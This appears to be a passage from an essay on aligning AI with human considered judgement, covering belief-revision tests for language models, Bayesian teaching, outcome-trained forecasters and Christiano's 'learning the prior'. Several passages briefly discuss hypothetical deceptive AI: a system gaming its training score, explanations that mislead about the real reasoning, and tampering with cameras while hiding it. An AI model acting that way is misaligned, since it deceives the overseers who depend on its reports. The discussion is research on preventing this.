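Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, raised a separate doubt about whether Centaur uses the task instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them when given only the sequence of choices. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

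This conclusion seems slightly too strong. Centaur did best with the original text in every comparison, so it was using some of the context. In the first two conditions, the remaining text also revealed a lot about the task, including how many points each choice earned. And a good predictor should use a person's habit of repeating choices, since the habit is real. But the result shows that a model can predict people better than the standard theories do with almost no information about the problem they are trying to solve. Such a model has little chance of predicting what they would conclude after more thought.

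In some later work, the model also writes out its reasoning. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained to predict people's choices between risky options with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The model's written reasoning causally affected its accuracy. This is outcome supervision with a human choice as the outcome, and it has the same limitation as before. Even when the model correctly predicts that someone will refuse a bet, the reasons it gives may not be the person's reasons.

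### Time budgets and time horizons

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, has studied much longer tasks. Its RE-Bench, from 2024, gave people and AI agents the same tasks under different time budgets. It is now out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but its design let researchers compare how much people and agents gained from extra time, which the 2018 study could measure only for people. However, RE-Bench scored the work that each produced, so an agent could succeed by matching a person's eight-hour score with a solution the person would never have thought of.

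METR's more recent measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates with more tasks. Human time serves here only as a measure of difficulty, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model thinks as well as a person does in eight hours. METR compares different tasks that take people different amounts of time, whereas a test of deliberation would follow the same question as people spend longer on it. If a person needs eight hours to fix a program and a model fixes it in ten minutes, the model has passed an eight-hour task, but this doesn't show whether it would agree with that person about anything they might change their mind about during those eight hours.

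The tasks are also short compared with the deliberation that matters here. Most of the tasks used for the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, as long as it can still check whether a model has succeeded. That would extend the measure to weeks of programming, but not to a question like whether a city should build a new airport. A month of thought might change a person's answer to that question, but no test can show whether the new answer is right.

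## Training models to revise beliefs as evidence arrives

The way an opinion changes can reveal faulty reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. If a planner can predict that more reading will make her less keen on a new airport, she has a reason to be less keen on it now.

### A test that needs no answer key

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

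The forecaster in the opening section started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and received news that was three times as likely if the event was coming. Suppose such news appears 60% of the time when the event is coming and 20% of the time when it is not. Before checking the news, the forecaster can then work out what the new estimate should be if it appears and if it doesn't.

| What the forecaster finds | Chance of finding it | New forecast | Change |
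|---|---|---|---|
| The news | 28% | 42.9% | +22.9 points |
| No news | 72% | 11.1% | −8.9 points |

The average change is 0.28 × 22.9 − 0.72 × 8.9, which is zero apart from rounding. In general, if someone who follows Bayes' rule gives a claim probability *p* now, the probability they expect, on average, to give it later is also *p*. Statisticians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale.

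The rule concerns the average change, not the most likely direction. This forecaster will lower the forecast 72% of the time without breaking the rule. Forecasts of whether something will happen by December often follow this pattern because they drop a little in each quiet week and occasionally jump.

Passing the test doesn't make someone a good reasoner, since a forecaster who never changes a forecast passes perfectly. A forecaster can also fail because the initial forecasts were bad, even when they handle new evidence well. If events forecast at 20% happen 40% of the time, good evidence will on average push those forecasts up.

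A related test, by Augenblick and Rabin, checks whether beliefs move too much. It measures the uncertainty in a belief *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), and compares the fall in uncertainty with the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a Bayesian the two are equal on average, and in the example both are about 0.020. Someone who swings back and forth without becoming surer has changed their belief more than the fall in uncertainty justifies.

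### How language models do on the test

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a measurement for language models. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, about opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then read the steps and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the model seemed to believe the claim at each point. The researchers fitted the line

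change in belief = *β*₁ × earlier belief + *β*₀ + error

and called the slope *β*₁ the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a Bayesian. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a model that starts at 50% stays there on average. Then a model that starts at 80% will climb by about 3 points per reasoning step, and one that starts at 20% will fall by about 3. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the forum opinions. Asking the models to think critically made almost no difference (0.072, against 0.075 without that instruction).

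The models could not search for new evidence, so most of this movement came from further thinking. The result is therefore evidence about whether longer reasoning brings a model closer to considered judgement. In these models, longer reasoning partly just strengthened the first impression.

Some of the positive slopes may come from models that start too cautiously, giving 60% to claims that they would put at 80% after working through the arguments. Such a model should have started higher, but its reasoning was not biased toward its first view. On forecasting questions, the set-ups with slopes further from zero also had less accurate forecasts, which suggests that not all of the movement was harmless. He and colleagues say that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, but a comparison between set-ups can only show that the two are correlated. They did not show the same link for paper reviews,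 and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to be a good measure of accuracy.

All three negative slopes came from models told to stick to their initial views, which should have had the opposite effect. So the score probably reflects other things besides stubbornness.

Noise in the measured beliefs can also distort the slope. If the judge scores the earlier belief too high, the next change will look too low, which pushes the slope below zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to AI agents, corrects for this by using the belief from one cycle earlier as a statistical stand-in. Such random noise can't explain the mostly positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the slope.

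Other researchers apply the rule to text the model itself produces. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests whether a model's prediction for the next item in a series matches, on average, its prediction for a later item after it has filled the gap with its own guesses. The guesses contain no new information, so they should not shift the prediction systematically. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar criterion to a model's successive answers to one question. The review *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass such tests and that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence should not matter, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then by 3.

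### How people revise

The classic finding is that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough when evidence arrives. In 1968, the psychologist Ward Edwards described them as conservative Bayesians. Suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 70% or 30% red chips, and the rest are blue. Someone draws a chip twelve times, putting it back each time, and gets eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue multiplies them by 3/7. The final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. A conservative Bayesian might stop at 75%.

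People also overreact, especially to recent and vivid events, and some economists blame this for excessive swings in financial markets. Underreacting, however, is not always a mistake. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that a more conservative rule can lead to better conclusions than Bayes' rule when a reasoner has the wrong model of how the evidence arises. Bayes' rule uses everything the model implies, including its errors. Someone who suspects that the chips were not drawn fairly is therefore right to settle on a probability below 97%.

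The best evidence on updating outside the laboratory comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed 515 forecasters, who could revise their probabilities on 481 questions at any time. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and revised by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, later made about five forecasts per question, with revisions of 11 points.

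To check whether these habits predicted skill, the researchers measured them on half of a forecaster's questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Their accuracy score doubles the usual squared error, so always saying 50% scores 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. One who made much smaller revisions (10 points instead of 20) was predicted to score 0.33, and one who made much larger revisions (31 points) was predicted to score 0.39. Updating more often had a similar benefit. Forecasters who kept re-entering their old number did slightly worse.

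Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a forecaster would improve by making smaller revisions. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but improved more over time. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 20–30% larger, average error fell by 0.3%. So these forecasters did revise too little, as Edwards would have expected, but only slightly.

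Training can change how people revise their forecasts. About half the forecasters, chosen at random, took a one-hour course that improved their accuracy by 8–10%. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that those who took it also revised their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts. The course was meant to improve accuracy in general, not to produce that pattern.

A model that imitated the average forecaster's records would learn to revise its forecasts rarely, in large steps, and slightly too little overall. Imitating superforecasters seems better, but their small steps suited them because their first forecasts were good. A model that copied the size of those steps without the knowledge behind the first forecasts would start with worse forecasts and correct them too slowly.

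### A formula as the teacher

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, so that the models would not learn human reasoning habits.

The task is to recommend flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The customer then reveals which flight they prefer, but never states their underlying preferences, which are a number (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for each feature. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible customers, excluding the one with 0 for every feature.

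The program starts by treating all 624 possible customers as equally likely. Each choice rules out the customers who would have picked another flight. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for every customer who would have made the choice and 0 for the rest. If 200 customers remain after the first choice, each now has a probability of 1/200. The program averages their preferences and recommends the flight that best fits the average. It is often wrong in early rounds, when many customers are still possible.

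The researchers trained two versions of each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One version imitated the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The other imitated an "oracle" that knew the customer's preferences and always recommended the right flight. After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of flights. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that matched the customer's choice, as a range across the three models. Random guessing would get 33%.

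| Assistant | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, after round 5 | Web shopping, after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 36–37 | 37–38 | 36–41 | 43–59 |
| Trained on correct answers | 43–50 | 53–62 | 48–56 | 61–66 |
| Trained on the program's guesses | 55–57 | 68–76 | 59–66 | 69–73 |
| People | 39 | 47 | – | – |
| The program itself | 58 | 81 | 81 | – |

The untrained models hardly learned anything from the customer's choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Both kinds of training helped a lot, but imitating the program's guesses worked better for every model, even though many of those guesses were wrong.

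After one round, the evidence may still fit hundreds of possible customers, and the right answer depends on which one the assistant is talking to. Two conversations can therefore be identical so far but have different right answers. The program's guess depends only on what the assistant has also seen, so training on it gives a consistent lesson about what to conclude from the evidence. Training on the right answer is like grading a forecast by a single outcome, while training on the program's guess is like grading it by the probability that the evidence supported.

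Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from larger training sets. Noise in the correct answers should average out with enough data, so it may not fully explain why the program's guesses worked better for training. The oracle's conversations also contained no mistakes, so a model trained on them never saw a customer correct the assistant. The researchers tested two alternative explanations for the advantage of the program's guesses, rejected both, and credited the Bayesian signal itself.

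The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Transferring it to hotels is relatively easy because the task has the same structure with different features. Web shopping is harder because it uses real products with written descriptions, and there are too many possible preferences to list, so the exact program would be hard to build. Models trained only on flights still improved at web shopping, although training directly on shopping data did better (81–84%).

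The 47% for people comes from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated customers. They learned more from the customer's choices than most untrained models did, but did much worse than the program. In another experiment, 500 people played the customer. They were harder for every assistant to predict than simulated customers, because their choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated. The models that had imitated the program still did better than those trained on correct answers, and better than the program itself. The program probably did worse because it applied Bayes' rule on the assumption that customers always choose according to their preferences, so one careless choice was enough to rule out a customer's real preferences permanently.

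The models in this study learned to imitate a formula's recommendations, without any written reasoning. The result is no evidence that models should imitate people, whose stated beliefs about the customer often disagreed with their own recommendations. Distilling an exact calculation works when someone can list the possibilities and say how likely each piece of evidence would be under each of them, which nobody can do for a question like whether a government will fall this year.

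### Whether the beliefs improved along with the answers

A model can recommend the right flights without being able to state the beliefs about the customer that would justify them. Qiu and colleagues tested for this by asking the models to rate the customer's preferences from 1 to 5, then working out which flight those ratings implied. After training on the program's guesses, Gemma, a model from Google, gave ratings that implied the right flight 72% of the time, close to the 76% it got by recommending directly. Qwen's ratings implied the right flight only 36% of the time, barely above chance, although its direct recommendations were right 68% of the time.

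Training on beliefs directly had the opposite problem. When Gemma learned to state the program's estimates of the customer's preferences, its ratings implied the right flight 79% of the time, but its recommendations were right only 55% of the time. When it was trained on both the estimates and the recommendations, its ratings implied the right flight 79% of the time and its recommendations were right 78% of the time. This combination worked best, and it is the closest the study comes to supervising a step of the reasoning as well as its result.

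A model's stated beliefs may also differ from those it uses. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the same trained models, mainly Gemma. They fitted simple statistical models, called probes, to that activity to recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes.

The version trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Probes could recover the right beliefs from the middle layers onward in both versions, but more accurately in the first. The first version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained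 version. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

The researchers then calculated which flight each model should have recommended, given the beliefs the probes had found. The model trained on the program's guesses did about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the model trained on correct answers did worse than its beliefs allowed, so it failed to use some of the information it had about the customer. Copying beliefs from the guess-trained model into the other improved the other's recommendations, but they were still worse than the guess-trained model's. This suggests that training on the program's guesses improved both the beliefs and the step from beliefs to a choice.

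The causal evidence is only partial. Tsvilodub and colleagues could change the model's recommendations by inserting a belief, but no single layer or position in the text accounted for the whole effect. The model also did not make better choices in conversations where its decoded beliefs were more accurate. A probe can find information that the model isn't using, so the 84% figure is better supported than the explanation of how the model reaches it.

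### Learning from how events turn out

Most real forecasts have no exact program to imitate, but many eventually have an outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used such outcomes to train a 14-billion-parameter model, one of the small models that had already imitated R1's reasoning traces. For each question, the model saw news headlines from before a certain date, reasoned, and gave a probability. Once the result was known, its reward was the negative of the squared error between its probability and the outcome. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and for the final version the team added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles.

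The method DeepSeek used for mathematics made the forecasts overconfident because it divides scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if an event has a 90% chance, the method can favor an attempt that says 100% over one that says 90%.

| Result | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Scores after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens (90% of the time) | −0.01 | 0 | −1 and +1 |
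| It fails (10% of the time) | −0.81 | −1 | +1 and −1 |

On average, an honest forecast of 90% earns more raw reward than a forecast of 100%, because the overconfident forecast loses much more in the rare failure than it gains the rest of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size, which gives the advantage to the 100% forecast because it wins nine times out of ten. In the experiment, 39.3% of this model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the team removed the division, only 7.9% were that extreme.

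The model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched languages, so the team added a grader that took away reward when the model did this or left out an explanation. The grader could also add reward for a good explanation, so the final training was not purely outcome supervision.

The test used 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. It would be zero if events forecast at 30% happened 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

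| Forecaster | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A small model trained on outcomes therefore beat a much larger general one, but the market did much better than both. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the model, because it had only headlines while traders could use anything they knew. The model's forecasts did contain some information that the market price didn't reflect. In simulated betting, it made $52 on bets costing $433, almost entirely on questions where the market put the probability between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it worked no better than chance. Other models have long since overtaken o1, so these figures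 show how forecasting models compared with markets in 2025, not how current ones do.

Newer projects have mostly given models more questions and tools. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from questions generated from daily news and matched OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which is fifteen times its size. In Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters received news summaries or a tool for reading Wikipedia as it stood at the time. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for this kind of training, reports that most of the improvement comes in the first pass through about a thousand questions.

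These projects use events that have already happened, so the answer can leak into the training. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise what had happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the leak by having agents forecast future events. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores each agent's reasoning and forecast, and trains on them after the event. *FutureWorld* reports that predictions improved over time, but how fast the agents learn depends on how long the outcomes take to arrive.

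Turtel's model forecast each question at only one date, so its training never directly rewarded good revisions. It might still learn to revise well, because expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability given all the evidence so far. If a model gave that probability at every date, without discarding earlier evidence, its revisions would average zero. A model that is only roughly calibrated could be right on average at each date and still overreact to every new headline. Running the martingale test on an outcome-trained forecaster, with the same questions at several dates, would show whether this happens.

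The tournament records would allow a more direct comparison of training on human steps with training on outcomes. One copy of a model could learn to imitate the most accurate forecasters' revisions, while another learned only from how the same questions turned out. If the first copy revised its forecasts more sensibly on unfamiliar questions, that would be evidence that good forecasters' revisions contain useful information that outcomes don't. In two seasons the organisers also logged how often forecasters clicked on news links, but clicks are only a rough guide to what someone read and don't show why it changed their mind.

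## Christiano's proposal to learn the human prior

A forecasting model such as Turtel and colleagues' learns from past events, but planners also want forecasts on questions unlike those, such as what a city will need in the 2050s. Many rules can fit the past equally well but disagree about the future, and a network's design and training method largely determine which one it learns. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way for people's judgement to determine the choice instead.

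A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. A network's prior is the tendency of training to favour some rules over others, such as those the optimiser finds most easily. Christiano thought this prior was very different from the beliefs of a person who had studied the same data. That person would generalise from the data in a human way, but a dataset can contain billions of examples, more than anyone has time to read.

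### Putting the data into notes

The past cases form a set *D*, where each case is a question *x* with a known answer *y*, and the new questions form a set *D\**. If both sets are small, a forecaster can study *D* and then answer every question in *D\**. If only *D\** is large, people can study *D* and answer a random sample of *D\**, and a network can learn from those answers to predict how they would answer the rest. The network then only handles questions of the kind it trained on, while people apply what they learned from *D* to *D\**.

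When *D* is too large to study, Christiano's solution is to search for a text, *Z*, that contains the lessons of the data. At its simplest, *Z* is a few pages of background beliefs, such as ways to extrapolate trends and estimates of important quantities. Someone who has never seen *D* can still judge how plausible *Z* is, which gives Prior(*Z*). They can also take *Z* as true and judge how likely each answer to a single question is. A network, *f*, learns to predict this second kind of judgement. The best *Z* is the one that maximises

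log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

where the sum runs over all the cases in *D*. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding. Apart from a constant, the total is the log of the probability that a person would give *Z* after seeing all the data. The sum is valid only if the cases are independent once *Z* is known, and this is also why nobody has to think about more than one case at a time.

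The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Start with a candidate *Z*.
2. People judge how plausible it is and use it to answer some of the questions in *D*, and networks learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
3. A search program changes *Z* to raise the total, and people supply new judgements as *Z* changes.
4. People use the winning text, *Z\**, to answer a random sample of *D\**.
5. A network learns to predict those answers and answers the remaining questions.

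In the comments, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop *f* from absorbing facts about the data in a form nobody could read. Christiano replied that *f* learns only to predict what a person would say given *Z*. A fact about the data therefore can't raise the total until it is in *Z*. The proposal uses known outcomes to select the background beliefs, as in outcome supervision, and trains *f* to get from those beliefs to an answer by imitating people.

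*Z* can also include uncertain beliefs, for instance that each infected person passes a disease to between two and three others. The first term of the formula then becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *Z* and the prior. This divergence measures how far the beliefs in *Z* have moved from the ones people started with.

### When the worse fit wins

Suppose a city has records of 100 building projects and wants to predict which future ones will finish late. One candidate *Z* contains the rule that projects with more than three contractors usually finish late. Another contains the rule that projects finish late if their reference number ends in 3, 7 or 8, unless work began on a Tuesday.

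| Rule | Log prior | Log likelihood of the 100 results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contractors | −5 | −40 | −45 |
| Reference number and weekday | −30 | −20 | −50 |

The contrived rule fits the records better. It gives the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 82%, against 67% for the simple rule. But people find the contrived rule so implausible that the simple rule's combined log score is higher by 5, which with natural logarithms means odds of about 148 to 1. If the contrived rule fits only by chance, it will fail on new projects, so using the prior will have prevented a mistake.

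The prior counts for less as the data grow. If each rule kept fitting as well as it has so far, the two would tie at 125 projects, and by 200 the contrived rule would lead by 15. This is reasonable, since someone who sees an odd rule keep succeeding should start to believe it. But with billions of examples, people's sense of what is plausible will matter mainly in choosing between texts that fit the data about equally well. That is also where it is most needed, because the data can't settle the choice.

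### Huskies on snow

Barnes, who had worked on the proposal with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrated it with such a tie in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). In a set of labelled photographs of many dog breeds, every husky happens to be standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. The available labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart.

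A network trained on the first set could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It could equally learn that any photograph with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. Both rules get every husky in the first set right, but the second misses huskies on grass.

In imitative generalisation, *Z* is a book of instructions for labelling dogs. People would label the first set equally well with either rule, so the likelihoods are the same. But they would find it much more plausible that a breed's name refers to the animal than to the ground under it, so the wolf-like description scores higher overall. The labellers then use the book with that description to label a sample of the second set. A network learns from those labels, so no network has to generalise from one set of photographs to the other.

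Barnes acknowledges that in practice, anyone with this problem would give the labellers an ordinary guide to dog breeds. The method is for subjects on which nobody has written a guide and the pattern is too complicated for people to find by looking at examples. Christiano told a commenter that the final network would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, because it learns from human labels just as existing classifiers do.

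In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes gave a more serious reason for wanting human generalisation, which is that training data contain mistakes. If a clerk in the building example always recorded late schools as on time, a model that predicted what the clerk would write would score better than one that predicted when projects finished. Barnes worried that training could favour a system that reasons about how to score well over one that honestly models the world. Nobody knows how a system that reasons about its score would behave on questions that people can't check. With a readable *Z*, people could at least see that the highest-scoring rule predicted what the clerk would write.

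### Why not just ask for an explanation?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on Barnes's post whether a simpler scheme would achieve the same thing. In his scheme, a developer would train a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound suspicious.

Barnes answered that nothing in this scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning that produced the prediction. The model could use snow to identify huskies but write a sensible paragraph about fluffy coats. Her version avoids this problem because people make the predictions using only the beliefs written in *Z*. A paragraph that sounds good but doesn't help them label dogs gets a low likelihood.

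Ngo also doubted that people are good enough at judging plausibility. They do badly even on fairly simple statements, which he thought was the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that science mostly adds evidence, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit it. She also argued that nobody has a better prior than a person with good AI assistance, who could always adopt the network's preferences if they seemed better. This is a reasonable case for using people's priors over the alternatives, but it doesn't show that those priors are good enough for subjects such as protein folding, where few people have any sense of what a plausible rule would look like.

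### Searching for *Z*

To compete with ordinary training, the search for *Z* must be nearly as easy as fitting a network to the data, but Christiano expected it to be harder. A network can be improved by small changes to its parameters, in directions that can be calculated, but there is no comparable way to improve a paragraph. The network *f* also has to learn how people would answer under many different background beliefs, which is harder than learning a single set of answers.

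He suggested having people write candidate texts or propose changes to the current one. A model could learn to imitate these proposals, and the search could run over the model's compact internal representation instead of raw text. The network *f* would also only need to be accurate for texts close to the current *Z*. Christiano thought it quite plausible that such a search would be easier than searching over networks, but he had no experiment to support this.

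### What a readable text can hold

Even a perfect search could find only what *Z* can express. People recognise dogs largely without words, and a few photographs would probably teach a labeller more than a page of description. Writing down everything that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has learned would take an enormous text that nobody could follow.

Barnes therefore considered making *Z* a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. Her analogy is a blind person trying to label the photographs. If *Z* were only text, they would have to follow instructions for calculating edges from individual pixels. They could instead run an annotated network and read that it had detected pointy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat.

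The notes also have to be true. If the developer's search labels a boat detector as an ear detector, people who rely on the label will misidentify the dogs, so the likelihood falls. If it labels a snow detector as a husky detector, people will do just as well on the first set of photographs, so the error has to lower the prior instead. It might, because people could see that the supposed husky detector took no input from ears, tail or coat.

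The most troublesome candidate is a *Z* that contains a large network and an instruction to copy its output. It fits the data extremely well, but people would again be trusting a network they don't understand. Barnes said on AXRP that the prior would have to penalize this *Z* so heavily that any text exposing more of the network's structure would score higher. It was unclear to her how to do this.

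The building example shows why this is difficult. The contrived rule led by 0.2 per case, which would add up to 200,000 over a million cases. A readable text that trailed the opaque network by that much could win only if people gave the network a log prior at least 200,000 lower than the text's. People can judge that one idea seems much less likely than another, but no one has an intuition for numbers that large.

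### Judging a text too long to read

If *Z* is as large as a library, people need help to use it. Christiano suggested amplification, in which a person hands parts of a question to copies of a model, or debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. The debaters could cite the few passages of *Z* that are relevant to a question, so the judge would not need to read the rest.

*Z* would also help debaters. On AXRP, Barnes imagined two debaters disagreeing about whether to solve a physics problem using forces or energy, when each can only claim that their approach has worked better in the past. Checking these claims would mean going through all the past problems during the debate. With imitative generalisation, one pass through the data would produce a *Z* that covers when each approach tends to work, and both debaters could cite it.

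The formula also requires judging the plausibility of the whole library, which is harder than using a few passages. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, examined this problem in his January 2021 notes, *Learning the smooth prior*. He imagines four statements that describe huskies in almost the same words, plus the statement that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being true. The four husky statements will almost always be true or false together, so the chance that all five statements are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Someone who treated all five as independent would calculate 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A large *Z* could contain huge numbers of overlapping statements, and a debater could make a good *Z* seem implausible by picking a set that looked independent.

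People usually deal with this by considering a few statements at a time. Irving asked whether the probability of the whole could be worked out from the probabilities of small groups. In general, it can't. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, any two of the statements "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match" are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is replaced with "the coins differ", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A judge who looked only at pairs couldn't tell these cases apart.

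Rohin Shah, who discussed the notes with Irving, thought ordinary debate might be enough. The debaters could split *Z* in half repeatedly until they disagreed about a single sentence. Irving objected that this seemed to assume small groups of statements were enough to work out the probability of the whole. Shah replied that the debaters would have to keep arguing about how likely the sentence was given everything else in *Z*, because a person couldn't tell immediately. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, and he took this as a sign that a workable version might not exist or might take work to find. He hoped an approximate rule about small groups, with a safety margin, would be good enough, but he thought the method might not work.

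If someone solved this problem, a model would have to be consistent across separate conversations. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which a fiscal stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply does not. A model could recommend the stimulus to one person and the minimum wage to another, and neither person would notice the conflict. Judging all of *Z* together should reveal it.

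### How good the answers would be

The proposal is meant to produce the considered judgement a person would reach after studying all of *D*. With a short *Z*, it produces only what the person would conclude after reading good notes about *D*. Christiano acknowledged that this is human-level only in a restricted sense. Someone who had practised on *D* for years would do better, just as an experienced doctor does better than a student with the doctor's textbook. An ordinary network fitted to *D* might also do better on questions like those in *D*, which would give developers a reason to prefer it. Christiano again proposed using a larger *Z* with amplification or debate, so the quality of the answers depends on methods that were unproven.

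The final network can also fail in ways that its training doesn't reveal. Daniel Kokotajlo described a network that trains on *N* human answers and then has to answer 10*N* more questions. If it has a 1/(10*N*) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question, it has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees good answers only on average and that developers would need another way to handle rare failures. He thought the method still helped, because without it they might not be able to tell which answers were bad.

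### Doubts and tests since 2020

Christiano was excited about the idea when he published it, though he said it could still fail for philosophical or technical reasons. About a year later, in reply to the commenter jon_crescent, he was a little less optimistic about compressing a huge *Z* into a model. He had first imagined that *Z* would be far larger than the network and that another model would unfold it piece by piece. He had since moved away from this, partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate. He now expected *Z* to be about the size of the network's parameters and to look a lot like them. Finding a version that people could reason with seemed "really hard" to him, and he wondered whether the proposal just restated the original problem.

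Irving also thought that *Z* would probably end up as the weights of a network. Barnes had said on the AXRP podcast in April 2021 that nobody had a version of the proposal that seemed likely to work, and that the central difficulty was similar to that of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. That December, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which a model predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would look good on camera only because they tampered with the cameras, and the model might contain information about the tampering that its output doesn't reveal.

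As of 2026, no one seems to have published a test of the full method. Qiu and colleagues' flight experiment is related because their models learned from a program that started with an explicit prior and updated it correctly. But the researchers listed every possible customer in advance, so they never had to search for *Z* or ask people how plausible it was.

A small test now looks feasible because language models can write and revise pages of notes, which makes searching over texts more practical than it was in 2020. One model could write notes from several years of resolved forecasting questions, and other models that had not seen those questions could judge the notes and apply them. Researchers could then compare the resulting forecasts with those of a network trained directly on the same outcomes, testing both on a different kind of question. This would follow Christiano's suggestion of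 studying the search first and assuming a reasonable prior. The models applying the notes would have to predate the events, or they might recall the answers and make useless notes look good. People would also have to replace the models as judges eventually, since the proposal depends on human priors being better than a network's.

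## Iterated amplification, which builds long tasks from short ones

Christiano's plan for a *Z* the size of a library relied on amplification, which he had proposed earlier as a way to train models. Amplification starts with human thinking in amounts that are practical for developers to record, such as fifteen minutes of one person's work, and tries to build from it answers that would take one person months.

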